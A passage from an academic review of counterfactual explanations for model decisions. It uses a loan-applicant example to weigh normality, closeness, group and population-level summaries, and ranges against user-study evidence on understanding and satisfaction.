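The experiments with billiard balls and a faulty machine show that these effects also occur outside stories about human behaviour. But in nearly all the experiments, participants already knew what was normal, either from everyday life or because the researchers had told them. Loan applicants often don't know what other customers save, and few people have any sense of which inputs are normal for a medical or industrial model. The experiments also measured regret, judgements about causes and the changes people imagine, rather than whether a contrast case helps someone understand a model.

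Some psychologists have studied explanations of AI decisions directly, but to answer other questions. Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, compared statements such as "if you had asked for a lower amount" with statements such as "because you asked for a high amount". This comparison concerns the form of the explanation, not how unusual the amount is.

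*How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations* (Dai, 2025) reports 13 experiments with 2,756 people. In five of them, an AI system recommended something other than the typical decision in a risky choice, and people switched to the unusual option when they received a counterfactual explanation. An explanation can therefore make people consider an alternative they would not normally choose, so a contrast case that only restores what is usual may sometimes tell people little they would not have thought of themselves.

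A direct test would show each participant one refused application along with the typical values for similar customers. Half would see an application with unusually low savings, and half one with an unusually low salary. The change needed in each feature, measured in MADs, would be the same size for both groups. Within each group, some participants would see a counterfactual that corrects the unusual feature, and others would see one that changes the ordinary feature. All participants would then predict the model's decisions on new applications. If people preferred the first kind of counterfactual but predicted no better with it, normality would predict which explanations feel natural but not which ones help people understand the model.

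Until there is such evidence, normality is most useful for choosing between valid changes that are about equally easy for the person to make. If our applicant could raise her salary as easily as her savings, the bank has some reason to mention her savings, because they are what sets her apart from similar customers.

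## How close the contrast should be

Our applicant would have got the loan with $30,000, $40,000 or $100,000 in savings. The $30,000 case lies exactly on the decision boundary, so she learns how far short she fell. The $100,000 case describes an obviously safe customer and tells her little about where the boundary is. Many methods look for the closest case with a different decision, as Amgoud and Cooper note, but experiments have given conflicting results on whether people want that case or learn the most from it.

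### The most similar world

The usual argument for closeness goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. In 1973, he proposed a way to judge statements of the form "if A had happened, C would have happened". Such a statement is true if C happens in the possible worlds where A happens but that otherwise resemble the real world as much as possible. To judge whether the applicant would have got the loan with $30,000 in savings, we imagine that she had saved more and that the bank had kept its rule, not that the bank had also closed down.

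Psychologists use a similar idea to describe how people think, which the review *Cognitive neuroscience of human counterfactual reasoning* calls the "nearest possible world" constraint. An imagined alternative should fit what happened before and make as few independent changes to the facts as possible. These limits distinguish it from fantasy. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) cites experiments in which people found an imagined event more plausible the more it resembled the real one.

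Lewis's theory supports closest-case explanations less than it may seem to. He used similarity to decide what stays the same once someone has named a change, not to decide which change to name. "Had you saved $30,000", "had you saved $100,000" and "had you earned $100,000" each lead to an approved loan in the most similar world where that change holds, so all three explanations are true. Only evidence about people can show which is most useful.

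### Near cases and recorded cases

Kuhl and colleagues tested this with another version of the alien-feeding game described earlier. In this version, more of one plant made the pack grow faster only if the mixture also included one or two leaves of a second plant or at least four of a third.

All the explanations showed mixtures that would have given a better result. One group saw the closest of these, while the other saw only those that also appeared in the model's training data, which was Kuhl and colleagues' standard of plausibility. They expected the second group to learn more because its examples were representative of the data.

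They recruited 100 people, 50 per group, and analysed the 74 who passed their checks for speed, attention and repetitive answers. Contrary to their prediction, the group that saw the closest mixtures did better, with significantly larger packs in the last two rounds (by 0.69 standard deviations in round 11 and 1.10 in round 12). The difference between the groups over the whole game was not significant (p = 0.11).

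The closest-case group may still have been choosing better mixtures well before round 11. Each round multiplies the size of the pack, so small advantages build up. For example, two packs of ten that grow by 20% and 30% a round would contain about 21 and 29 aliens after four rounds, but 89 and 233 after twelve.

The groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they chose or in their answers to the questions after the game.

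| Average result after the game | Closest cases (40 players) | Training-data cases (34 players) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about which plants mattered, out of five | 2.85 | 3.21 |
| Correct answers about which plants did not matter, out of five | 3.13 | 3.18 |
| Rating of how helpful the feedback was | 3.70 | 3.64 |
| Rating of how well they could use it | 3.78 | 3.61 |
| Rating of how useful it would be to others | 3.75 | 3.65 |

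The closest cases therefore helped people feed the aliens but not explain what the aliens needed. Guessing would have given 2.5 correct answers on average on each of the first two questions, and the closest-case group did not score significantly higher than that on the question about which plants mattered. The ratings also did not indicate that one kind of feedback worked better. Kuhl and colleagues call for larger studies to confirm the result, partly because they had to exclude about a quarter of the players.

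### Why an unfamiliar subject may matter

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that the result depended on the players not knowing what the aliens should eat. No mixture of alien plants looks strange to a beginner, whereas most people would notice something wrong with a loan applicant aged 140. If every mixture seems equally likely, a suggestion may seem reasonable mainly because it resembles what the player just chose. They also suggest that a near miss may motivate people to improve, and that a mixture that differs from the player's choice in many ways may be harder to take in.

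The dataset's design suggests another explanation. The full dataset contained every mixture equally often, and the training data were a random sample from it, so a mixture in the sample was no more typical of the alien world than one outside it. Restricting suggestions to the sample made them more distant without making them more realistic. The experiment is good evidence that nearer cases can help people more than distant ones, but it shows little about whether people should see a realistic case or a closer, unrealistic one.

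In a bank's records, by contrast, some combinations of age, salary and savings are common and others never occur. People may also value realism more there. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) describes studies by Maximilian Förster and colleagues in which people rated counterfactuals from Förster's own method as more typical, realistic and suitable than those from Wachter's search. But ratings do not show whether people learned more, and in the alien game they did not match performance.

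### How people correct a picture

Delaney and colleagues had people make contrast cases themselves. They collected handwritten digits that a neural network had misclassified, such as a 5 that it had labelled 3. Forty-two computer-science students each corrected 50 of these images with an on-screen pen and eraser, to help the program label them correctly. The researchers told half the students to make the smallest changes they could. In a separate pilot, five students corrected 30 doodles of objects such as helicopters and pizzas.

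Delaney and colleagues compared the students' edits with those of four methods: Wachter's search, Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method, CEM, and Revise. CEM makes small changes and uses an autoencoder to keep them realistic, while Revise searches the codes of a generative model.

On the digits, people changed the images more than every method except Revise did. Students who had to make the smallest possible changes edited less than the other students, but still more than the three methods other than Revise. The next table shows how confident the network was in the intended label after each kind of edit, averaged over repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off.

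| Source of the edit | Confidence, digits | Confidence, doodles |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter's search | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| CEM | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Prototypes | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Revise | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| People | 0.94 | 0.71 |

Revise changed the digits at least as much as people did, but the network was much less confident that Revise's results belonged to the intended class. A large change is therefore not enough to make a clear example of that class. People's edits were also the most similar to prototypes, the typical images of the class.

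For example, the network had labelled a doodle of a helicopter a mushroom, and people corrected it by adding rotor blades. The methods changed a few pixels, which was barely visible. Rotor blades cover many pixels, but to a person they are a single part of the picture. Delaney and colleagues conclude that people look for a small difference, as Lewis's theory suggests, but measure it by meaning instead of by pixels.

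The task may have encouraged large edits. The students could not see where the network's decision boundary lay, so the safest way to get a 5 recognised was to draw an unmistakable one. They were also repairing pictures rather than explaining a mistake to someone else.

Delaney and colleagues compared the methods with the average of all the students' edits to each image. Averaging cannot have exaggerated the size of the edits, because the average image is never further from the original than the edited images are on average. But it smooths out quirks, which may have made the human edits look more typical than most of them were.

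The experiment doesn't show which of the images people produce would help them learn about the network. Someone who already knows what a 5 looks like learns little about the network from a perfect 5. An image altered just enough to change the network's label could be more informative, as long as the viewer can see what changed.

### Do people prefer a fuller plan?

*Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (Williams, Katakkar and colleagues, 2024) measures the distance to a contrast case from a point between the person's values and the average in the data. A setting called α (alpha) places this point close to the person's own values when it is near 1, as in closest-case methods, and close to the average when it is near 0, which resembles the normality rule in the previous section. If the average customer earns $95,000 and has $29,000 in savings, an α of 0.5 puts the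 point for our applicant at $85,000 and $27,000. The search then looks for an approved case near that point.

Williams and colleagues ran an online survey on which kinds of cases people found more satisfying. Each participant saw twelve pairs of explanations, chose one from each pair and gave a reason. The explanations came from three methods. DiCE keeps changes small. FACE moves from one recorded case to a similar one until it reaches a case with the intended outcome, which may be far from the starting case. The researchers' own method falls between the two. The table shows the clearest preference for each dataset.

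| Decision | Choices | Clearest preference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, using German data | 430 | The researchers' method over FACE | 0.062 |
| Whether someone earns over $50,000 | 573 | FACE over DiCE | 0.084 |
| Lung cancer, using artificial data | 481 | DiCE over FACE | 0.014 |

Williams and colleagues report that people preferred distant cases because they saw them as detailed plans that offered more ways to act. They base this on people's written reasons. In the credit survey, people cited greater detail as their main reason for 28 choices and fewer changes for only two. In the income survey, the figures were at least 40 and eight. These comments clearly favour longer explanations, but only about 7% of the choices came with a comment asking for more detail. The comments also concern the number of changes, not their size, so an explanation with six small changes would offer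 more detail than one with a single enormous change.

The choices themselves show no general preference for distant cases. Only one of the nine comparisons (three pairs of methods on three datasets) was significant. It favoured DiCE, but may be due to chance. If the methods were equally popular, nine independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 37% of the time. The choices were also not fully independent, because each person made several.

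The comments also suggest that people cared about which features changed. One participant in the lung-cancer survey wrote, "i take yellow fingers over anxiety any day." In the income survey, one person rejected an explanation that suggested working 99 hours a week, because that was too many. Williams and colleagues think DiCE may have done well on the lung-cancer data because it changed fewer features and so was less likely to include a change that people disliked.

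### Closeness as effort

If people judge a contrast case by how hard it would be to reach, distance should reflect how much effort each person thinks it would take. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested this with imaginary refused loans. In a pilot with 20 people, each question offered two ways to get approved, one closer by the usual measure and the other closer by a measure that gave more weight to features the researchers considered hard to change.

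People chose the first about 64% of the time. They often disagreed with the researchers about what was hard. For example, one participant would rather have moved from a private employer to a government job than borrowed less.

In the main study, 41 people each took part in two interviews. In the first, they chose between two changes in each of 25 scenarios, and the researchers used these choices to estimate how hard each person found it to change each feature. In the second, people chose between the case that was closest by the usual measure and one that was closer when the features were weighted by these estimates. Across 15 scenarios, they chose the personally weighted case 80% of the time.

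People also had limits on the changes they would consider. One person could not imagine getting a raise of more than 20% without changing jobs. Another would not try to raise a credit score above 780, because that would take years of on-time payments. Using round numbers in the explanation made almost no difference.

Choudhury and colleagues therefore propose removing every option that exceeds one of the person's limits, then picking the remaining option with the smallest personally weighted distance. Suppose our applicant finds a unit of savings twice as hard to change as a unit of salary and will not plan on a raise above 20%. As before, $5,000 of savings or $20,000 of salary counts as one unit.

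| Change | Usual distance | Her weighted distance | Within her limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 more savings | 1.00 | 2.00 | Yes |
| $25,000 more salary | 1.25 | 1.25 | No, a 33% raise |
| $10,000 more salary and $3,000 more savings | 1.10 | 1.70 | Yes |

The usual measure selects the change in savings. Her own weights alone would select the change in salary, but that change exceeds her limit, so the rule selects the mixed change.

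The rule correctly predicted 27 of the 32 choices in which both options were acceptable. Choudhury and colleagues warn that this result may be too favourable, because they designed the rule using data from the same study. They also recruited many participants through student mailing lists and personal contacts, and nobody had to make the changes they chose. Even so, the study supports measuring distance by personal effort more strongly than the survey comments support choosing distant cases.

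### Do the usual measures match people's judgements?

In March 2026, researchers reported a more general test of the measures developers use to compare counterfactuals. They asked 167 people to rate 85 explanations drawn from data on mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and compared the ratings with seven automatic measures, including proximity and sparsity. Over all the explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with people's overall ratings. The trust score is higher when a contrast case is closer to recorded cases from its own class than to those from any other class. The correlation was 0.31, so the trust score accounted for less than 10% of the variation in the ratings.

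The results also differed between datasets. For mushrooms, several measures, including proximity and sparsity, had moderate to strong negative correlations with satisfaction. The correlations were mostly positive for obesity and all weak for heart disease. The researchers interpret the mushroom result as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. But 1 on the rating scale meant "definitely yes", so this interpretation is right only if they reversed the scores before the analysis. Either way, the measures were not consistently related to people's ratings.

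One possible reason is that the mushroom model had two possible outcomes and the obesity model had seven. Combining the measures did not help much. Even the best combination accounted for only about a third of the variation in satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations.

### What decides the right distance

How close the contrast should be depends first on what the person will do with the explanation. If our applicant wants to know the bank's cutoff for approval, she needs a case just past it. If she wants to get approved next year, the easiest action matters more than the closest case, as *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) also argues. In the alien game, players could try a suggestion immediately and soon get more feedback, so small corrections were enough to make progress.

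Familiarity with the subject probably matters too. A loan officer may dismiss an explanation that describes an impossible customer, whereas a beginner may not notice the problem and may find a small change easier to follow. This suggests showing beginners the closest case and being stricter about realism with experts. This is a guess because none of these experiments compared beginners with experts on the same task. Researchers could test it by giving two groups the alien game with the same rules and data, but using familiar plant names for only one group.

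The meaning of "close" depends on the kind of data. For images, the better target is the smallest change that a person can see and name, such as adding rotor blades without redrawing the whole helicopter.

Developers can't yet rely on automatic measures to find such images. *Does Target Class Matter?* (Kareem, Bosman and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods and found that measures of plausibility often disagreed. On handwritten digits, the prototype method came first on a measure of how well autoencoders can reconstruct the image, but last on a measure of whether neighbouring pixels have similar values, as they do in ordinary pictures. One of its images had a checkerboard pattern in the corner that any viewer would notice, so developers should check images by eye before showing them to users.

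## Covering several decisions with one contrast

Each contrast case described so far explains a single decision. People who have to deal with many similar decisions at once may learn more from one case that fits several of them than from a separate case for each.

### Five sick cows

The idea came from dairy farmers who were trying out models that predict mastitis, an inflammation of the udder. A good prediction lets a farmer isolate and treat a sick cow without giving antibiotics to healthy ones. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (Warren, Keane and colleagues, 2023) describes a farmer who sees that five cows will probably fall ill, all with white blood-cell counts of about 100 units. Separate explanations might tell him that the first cow would have been classed as healthy if its count were 19, and the second if its count were 74. Such different numbers make the cows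 seem less alike than they are.

A group counterfactual gives the same target value for every case in a group, such as a count of 54. Farmers in focus groups said this would tell them more about patterns of illness in the herd and help them decide on treatment. Warren and colleagues expect the same benefits for doctors with several similar patients and for technicians with identical machines that keep breaking down.

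They also cite psychological research, including work by Tania Lombrozo, which found that people prefer explanations that cover more. For example, people prefer a diagnosis that accounts for three symptoms to one that accounts for only one. Repeating one target should also give people less to remember.

This research supports group counterfactuals only indirectly. A single disease can cause all three symptoms, but five cows that share a target value may have high counts for five different reasons. In two experiments with 213 and 313 people, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* also found that the preference for simple explanations depended on, among other things, how probable the explanation was and whether it concerned causes or effects.

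### Finding a shared target

Group-CF, a four-step method from Warren and colleagues, starts with one case and its nearest neighbours among cases that received the same decision. Suppose the bank has refused our applicant, who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings, and two similar people. Dan earns $70,000 and has $27,000 in savings, and Eva earns $85,000 and has $24,000. To reach the threshold by saving more, our applicant needs total savings of $30,000, Dan needs $31,000 and Eva needs $28,000.

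1. It generates an ordinary counterfactual for each person and counts which features change most often. Any method will do, and Warren and colleagues used DiCE. Suppose DiCE raises savings for our applicant and Dan but salary for Eva. Savings win by two to one, and the method notes that they need to go up.
2. It takes values for that feature from real cases with the other outcome. Here, it might find approved customers with savings of $29,000, $30,000, $31,000 and $40,000.
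3. It copies each value into all three applications.
4. It runs the model on the results and picks the value that changes the most decisions.

| Savings target | Our applicant's score | Dan's score | Eva's score | Who gets the loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $29,000 | $220,000 | $215,000 | $230,000 | Eva |
| $30,000 | $225,000 | $220,000 | $235,000 | Our applicant and Eva |
| $31,000 | $230,000 | $225,000 | $240,000 | All three |
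| $40,000 | $275,000 | $270,000 | $285,000 | All three |

The last two targets both cover everyone. Group-CF chooses by coverage alone, so it needs an extra rule to prefer $31,000 to $40,000. Like the other methods that borrow from real cases, it also depends on which records are available. If no approved customer had savings between $30,000 and $40,000, the only options would be a target that leaves Dan out or one far higher than anyone needs.

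Even with the best target, two of the three people would save more than they need to. Our applicant would save $6,000 instead of $5,000, and Eva would save $7,000 instead of $4,000. Only Dan, who needs the highest savings, gets an accurate figure.

### Did group counterfactuals help people?

Warren and colleagues tested the method on 207 people, using census records and a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the training phase, participants guessed the model's prediction for 40 people, then saw the right answer and an explanation. In the test phase, they guessed for 40 new people without any help.

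The training phase used 40 people, in eight sets of five similar cases. One group of participants saw a separate counterfactual for each person. For instance, one man would have earned over $50,000 if he had worked 45 hours a week and had a doctorate. A second group saw shared targets, such as 50 hours and a bachelor's degree for everyone in the set. A third group saw the same targets with a hint that the person was "part of a group of people with similar characteristics".

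| Average result | Separate cases | Shared targets | Shared targets with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions in the test | 81.6% | 83.9% | 83.2% |
| Improvement since training, in percentage points | 1.9 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| Confidence in own predictions, from 1 to 5 | 3.96 | 3.94 | 4.05 |
| Satisfaction, total of eight questions | 26.6 | 25.8 | 28.5 |
| Trust, total of eight questions | 24.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 |

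Accuracy differed by about one question in 40. The type of explanation had no significant overall effect on accuracy (p = 0.84), confidence, satisfaction or trust. The paper gives the same test result for confidence and satisfaction (p = 0.243), which looks like a copying error. Its averages and standard deviations for satisfaction imply a p-value of about 0.06, which is still not quite significant.

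Warren and colleagues nevertheless report "modest but definite improvements". They base this on a different test, which looks for a predicted order in which separate cases score lowest, shared targets score in the middle, and shared targets with a hint score highest. All four measures showed a significant trend in this direction, but only the averages for trust follow the order. People who saw shared targets without the hint were slightly less satisfied and less confident than people who saw separate cases, and they were more accurate than people who also got the hint.

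The trend test is also weaker evidence than its p-values suggest. It ranks the three groups of participants on each question separately, so it treats the eight satisfaction questions as independent results. If one group happened to include more people who are easily pleased, it would probably give higher ratings on all eight, and the test would count this as a consistent trend.

The hint may have mattered more than the shared targets, at least for satisfaction. Nobody saw separate cases with a hint, so the experiment can't show whether telling people that cases are related would have been enough. Accuracy across all participants rose from 79.5% in training to 82.9% in the test, but every group got explanations, and people might have improved without them after seeing 40 right answers.

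The method might do better elsewhere. Participants were right about 80% of the time from the start, which left little room for improvement. The 40 training cases also came in random order, so people in the same set could appear far apart and the repetition was easy to miss. Sets whose members appeared closer together tended to have higher accuracy during training. This link was strongest for shared targets with a hint (a correlation of −0.69 between the gaps and accuracy), though with only eight sets, even that correlation is not statistically significant. Warren and colleagues recommend showing grouped cases one after another, but seeing similar people together may help whatever the explanation, since the link was also slightly stronger for separate cases (−0.43) than for shared targets without a hint (−0.38).

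The test phase did not resemble the farmer's situation either. Participants had to predict outcomes one by one for 40 randomly selected people, instead of spotting a pattern or choosing a treatment for a whole group. *Explaining Multiple Instances Counterfactually* (Warren, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) reports user tests of group counterfactuals beyond the 2023 experiment.

### Summaries for a whole population

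Someone checking a model before the bank starts to use it needs to know what everyone it refuses would have to change to be approved, and whether some groups would have to change more than others. One applicant's counterfactual doesn't show this, and she can't read thousands of them.

Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020) introduced AReS in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*. It summarizes the changes in a short list of two-level rules. The outer level is a subgroup, and the inner level is a change for its members. In a rule for the loan model, the outer level might be applicants under 30, and the inner level might be raising savings from below $28,000 to $31,000. The auditor can choose the subgroups, such as men and women, or let the method find them.

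AReS first collects conditions that occur often in the data and then searches for a set of rules that does well on four counts:

- few people follow a rule and are still refused
- many refused people have a rule that applies to them
- the changes are small and involve features that are easy to change
- the list is short, with few conditions in each rule.

To find out which features are easy to change, Rawal and Lakkaraju ask experts to compare them two at a time, because few people could put an exact number on the difficulty of earning more. If a and b are the difficulties of changing salary and savings, the model they use gives the share of comparisons in which salary comes out as harder:

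share = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If experts pick salary in three comparisons out of four, a must be about 1.1 higher than b.

A fixed rule forces a choice between covering many people and asking little of them. Suppose the bank wants to recommend the same increase in savings to Dan, Eva and our applicant. An extra $4,000 is enough for Dan and Eva but not for our applicant. An extra $5,000 covers all three, but Dan and Eva would save $1,000 more than necessary.

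*GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) avoids much of this by fixing only the direction of the change and letting the amount vary from person to person. It tests changes of equal size in many directions and keeps the direction that changes the most decisions. In the loan example, it would compare an extra $5,000 of savings with an extra $20,000 of salary, since each counts as one unit. The extra savings get all three people approved, while the extra salary leaves our applicant at $220,000, so the method picks savings. It then finds the smallest sufficient amount for each person.

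| What the three people share | Our applicant saves | Dan saves | Eva saves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A target of $31,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 | $7,000 | $17,000 |
| An increase of $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Only the direction, towards more savings | $5,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $13,000 |

The auditor can read the last row as one sentence, "These people need between $4,000 and $5,000 more in savings." But she loses the single target that a farmer could remember.

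How to vary the amount is less obvious for categories, such as renting or owning a home. Ley and colleagues proved that moving further in one direction adds if-then rules that all lead to the same category. For example, a direction might score renting at 0, a mortgage at 0.5 and outright ownership at 1. Renters become owners once the amount is above 1, and people with mortgages do too once it is above 2.

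Ley and colleagues also explain why an auditor needs both full coverage and the lowest possible costs. Suppose men and women are equally far from approval, and anyone could qualify by saving $5,000 more. If a method finds this change for the men but finds only a $25,000 increase in income for the women, the women's change costs 1.25 units instead of 1. The auditor would see a bias that came from the search, not the model. A method that explains only some of the refusals can mislead her in the same way, because the people it leaves out may be the furthest from approval.

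In these examples, someone has already chosen the groups, but later methods try to find them too. *Unifying Perspectives* (2024) describes a single optimisation that forms the groups and finds their counterfactuals at the same time. The same optimisation can also produce individual or global explanations. *FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) uses a graph-based method to find subgroups with similar counterfactuals while respecting limits on what people can change. *Mathematical optimization modelling for group counterfactual explanations* (2024) sets out different rules for matching a group of counterfactuals to a group of people.

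### How well the summaries work

*GLANCE* (2024) presents another method, which covers a population with a small number of actions. With eight actions and candidates from DiCE, one version changed between 94.6% and 99.9% of decisions on five datasets. The effort required by the actions depended heavily on the source of the candidates. On income data, actions based on nearest neighbours changed as many decisions as those based on DiCE but required about five times as much effort. On home-equity loan data, randomly sampled actions required a third as much effort as DiCE's but changed 80% of decisions instead of 96%.

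Furman and colleagues also included methods of this kind in the CEL benchmark.

| Method | Covers | Validity | Cost and realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| AReS | Whole population | Moderate, and only 17% on census income data | Close cases when it works, but the least plausible and with more features changed |
| GLOBE-CE | Whole population | Perfect or nearly so | Small changes |
| GLANCE with one group | Whole population | Perfect or nearly so | More distant cases |
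| GLANCE with several groups | Subgroups | As high as methods for individuals | Less plausible than individual cases |
| T-CREx | Subgroups | Very low | Closer and more plausible than GLANCE's when it works |

AReS and T-CREx may look better on distance than they are. If a method succeeds mainly with people who were almost approved, its successful cases will be close even if its search is poor. For example, the $4,000 increase has a lower average cost than the $5,000 increase only because the average excludes our applicant, who needs the most.

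The benchmark may also understate how well AReS works. Rawal and Lakkaraju designed AReS to give different subgroups different rules, and found that it did about as well as methods for individuals on data about credit, bail and reoffending. Furman and colleagues describe it as a search for one fixed change that suits everyone, which is a much harder task. The benchmark result is good evidence that a single fixed change often fails for a large population, but weaker evidence against rules for subgroups.

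GLANCE succeeds with subgroups, but a change that suits the typical member of a group can also give members at the edge combinations of values that are rare in the data. Eva earns the most of our three applicants, so a shared target based on Dan's needs leaves her furthest past the threshold.

These results concern only the changed inputs, not whether the summaries help people. Ley and colleagues report that machine-learning practitioners detected biases more reliably with GLOBE-CE than with earlier methods. People in Rawal and Lakkaraju's study also found biases using AReS, but Warren and colleagues note that the study had only 21 participants.

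### Giving a range instead of a point

An explanation for one person can also give a range for each feature instead of a single changed input, chosen so that every combination within the ranges leads to the other outcome. The system could tell our applicant that she would have got the loan with a salary between $75,000 and $85,000 and savings between $30,000 and $40,000. The worst combination in these ranges scores exactly $225,000, so all the others pass too.

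A range shows her that she does not need exactly $30,000 and that a slightly higher balance will not hurt her. The upper limits could mislead her, though, because the model would also approve her with $45,000 in savings. A bank that knows this should tell her "at least $30,000". Some methods for finding ranges also do not guarantee that every point in a range is valid.

In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (2024), VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues compared ranges directly with single points. They showed 252 people explanations of refused loans, presented as a table, text or a diagram. Participants then answered twelve questions of three kinds: which change would most likely get an application approved, whether the model would approve a new application, and which feature of an approved application would be most likely to get it refused if changed slightly.

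| Average score | Points | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 12 | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| How well people felt they understood, out of 25 | 13.49 | 18.33 |
| Confidence, out of 4 | 1.31 | 2.17 |

All three differences were highly significant. People were also more satisfied with ranges and trusted the model somewhat more. Using diagrams instead of text did not significantly change understanding, but people who saw diagrams finished about two minutes sooner.

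This effect is much larger than any in the group-counterfactual study, but the questions favoured ranges. Participants could look at the explanation while they answered, and a range often contains the answer. Someone who knows that savings between $30,000 and $40,000 are enough can see that $32,000 is enough, while someone who knows only about $30,000 has to guess. Of the 125 people who saw points, 45 wrote that they had judged a new application by how close it was to the suggested one. The study therefore shows that ranges are easier to use correctly, but not whether people learned how the model behaves elsewhere.

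Röber, Goedhart and colleagues tested that more directly in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (2026). In their three-part experiment, 236 people estimated Dutch house prices with the help of a model. One group received no explanations, and the others received either a ranking of important features, a single counterfactual or a counterfactual with ranges. Both kinds of counterfactual described a similar house that the model would value at €50,000 less.

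| Task | Result for ranges, compared with no explanation | Result for single points, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the real price of 20 houses after seeing the model's estimate and the explanation | Significantly smaller errors | Not quite significant (p = 0.079) |
| Estimate the real price and the model's estimate for 20 more houses before seeing either | No significant difference | No significant difference |
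| For 30 houses, choose whether to let the model estimate the price | Chose the model significantly more often | No significant difference |

Röber and colleagues treat the first result as better understanding and the third as "demonstrated trust", which people show by relying on the model rather than by filling in a questionnaire. Ranges did significantly better than no explanation and single points narrowly missed significance, but the difference between ranges and single points was not significant. The results therefore don't support their conclusion that ranges are clearly superior to the other explanations.

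The second task comes closest to measuring prediction accuracy, and no explanation helped with it. Participants could do well on the first task by staying close to the model's estimate without knowing how the model had reached it, so that task measures something else. The greater reliance in the third task disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. Relying on the model was useful in this experiment because people tended to make larger errors on their own than the model did, but relying as readily on a worse model would do harm.

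The two studies are fairly consistent. Ranges helped when people could see the explanation, but much less, if at all, when they had to predict the model's decisions without it. That is enough to recommend giving ranges to an applicant, who can keep the letter and check her savings against it.

### When a person needs a case of her own

Grouping suits people who handle many similar decisions and can act on all of them together, as the farmer can. The evidence that it improves their understanding is weak, but it has little downside for them if the explanation names the cases it covers and shows them one after another. The hint seems worth including, since people who saw shared targets without it were the least satisfied. A bank clerk could see that all three refusals depend on savings, that $31,000 would be enough for each, and what each person's own figure is.

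Applicants should get those individual figures. Eva would have to save $7,000 to reach the shared target, but $4,000 would get her the loan. The pattern doesn't help her, because she has only her own application to think about. Choudhury and colleagues found that people disagree about which changes are hard, so a target chosen by majority vote could suit most of a group and still be wrong for her.

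A shared target can also hide a mistake. Suppose our applicant had $30,500 in savings when she applied, but the bank recorded $25,000 by accident. If the bank tells her she needed $30,000, she will notice she had enough and complain. If it tells her she needed $31,000, she will think she fell $500 short and accept the refusal, although her correct score is $227,500.

An auditor can use rules for subgroups to decide where to look, but she should compare each person's smallest change before she concludes that the model treats one group worse. A shared target would make our three applicants' savings requirements look identical, although they differ by up to $3,000.

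The bank has made no decision about people who have not applied yet, so a general rule may be the only honest answer it can give them. It could announce that anyone who earns at least $70,000 and has at least $31,000 in savings will qualify. This is true of its model, although some people who fall short of one of these figures would also qualify.

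## Whether to follow what people prefer

People tend to like contrast cases that change something they control or that replace something unusual. A bank could survey its customers and always show the kind of case they like best. Whether the bank should do this depends on how closely people's liking for an explanation matches its usefulness to them.

### The case for following preferences

An explanation fails if its audience can't use it. A counterfactual that changes eleven features may describe the model perfectly, but an applicant who gives up after the third will learn little from it. Miller's complaint that researchers rely on their own intuition about good explanations is another reason to consider what users prefer, since the obvious alternative is to ask them.

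Few researchers follow what people prefer. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review in which only about 7% of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations tested specific properties of their method with users. Developers who ignore users' preferences are therefore usually choosing contrast cases according to their own.

Preferences can also contain information that the bank can't get any other way. They may reflect how hard each change is for a particular person or, if Hitchcock and Knobe are right about unusual causes, which remedies are likely to work again.

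These arguments are strongest when the question is what a person can do. Our applicant can judge better than anyone else whether she could save another $5,000, but she is much worse at judging whether an explanation has taught her how the model works.

### Satisfaction without better predictions

Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 127 people and a simulated app called SafeLimit, which predicts whether a drinker is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app uses the drinker's weight, gender, units of alcohol, drinking time and whether their stomach is full. In the training phase, participants judged 40 drinkers and saw the app's answer after each one. One group also saw a counterfactual, such as that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. A second group also saw a cause, such as that John was over the limit because he drank four units.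 A control group saw only the answer. Everyone then judged 40 new drinkers without seeing answers or explanations.

| Average result | Counterfactual | Cause | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, both phases | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction, out of 40 | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust, out of 40 | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

People who saw counterfactuals were significantly more satisfied and trusting than people who saw causes, but not significantly more accurate. The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the control group, by just under two questions in 40. The control group's satisfaction and trust ratings fell between those of the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either. Counterfactuals may therefore seem popular partly because people liked the causes so little.

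A safer reading of the result is that counterfactuals raised satisfaction a good deal compared with causes, and accuracy by little or nothing. The study was too small to show that people learn equally well from both kinds of explanation. Individual scores had a standard deviation of eight or nine percentage points, and each group had only about 42 people. The researchers would have needed more than 200 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 2.2 points.

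Accuracy improved between the training and test phases, but only on questions about gender and stomach fullness. Warren and colleagues do not attribute this to the explanations, because the pattern did not differ significantly between the three groups. Gender and stomach fullness have two possible values each, while drinking time had 60 values in the experiment and weight had 36, so practice alone may have been enough to learn the simpler features. This weakens the argument for building explanations from categorical differences, because people seem to find categorical features easier to learn about with or without explanations. The questions also told participants which feature to consider, whereas someone using a real app would have to work that out.

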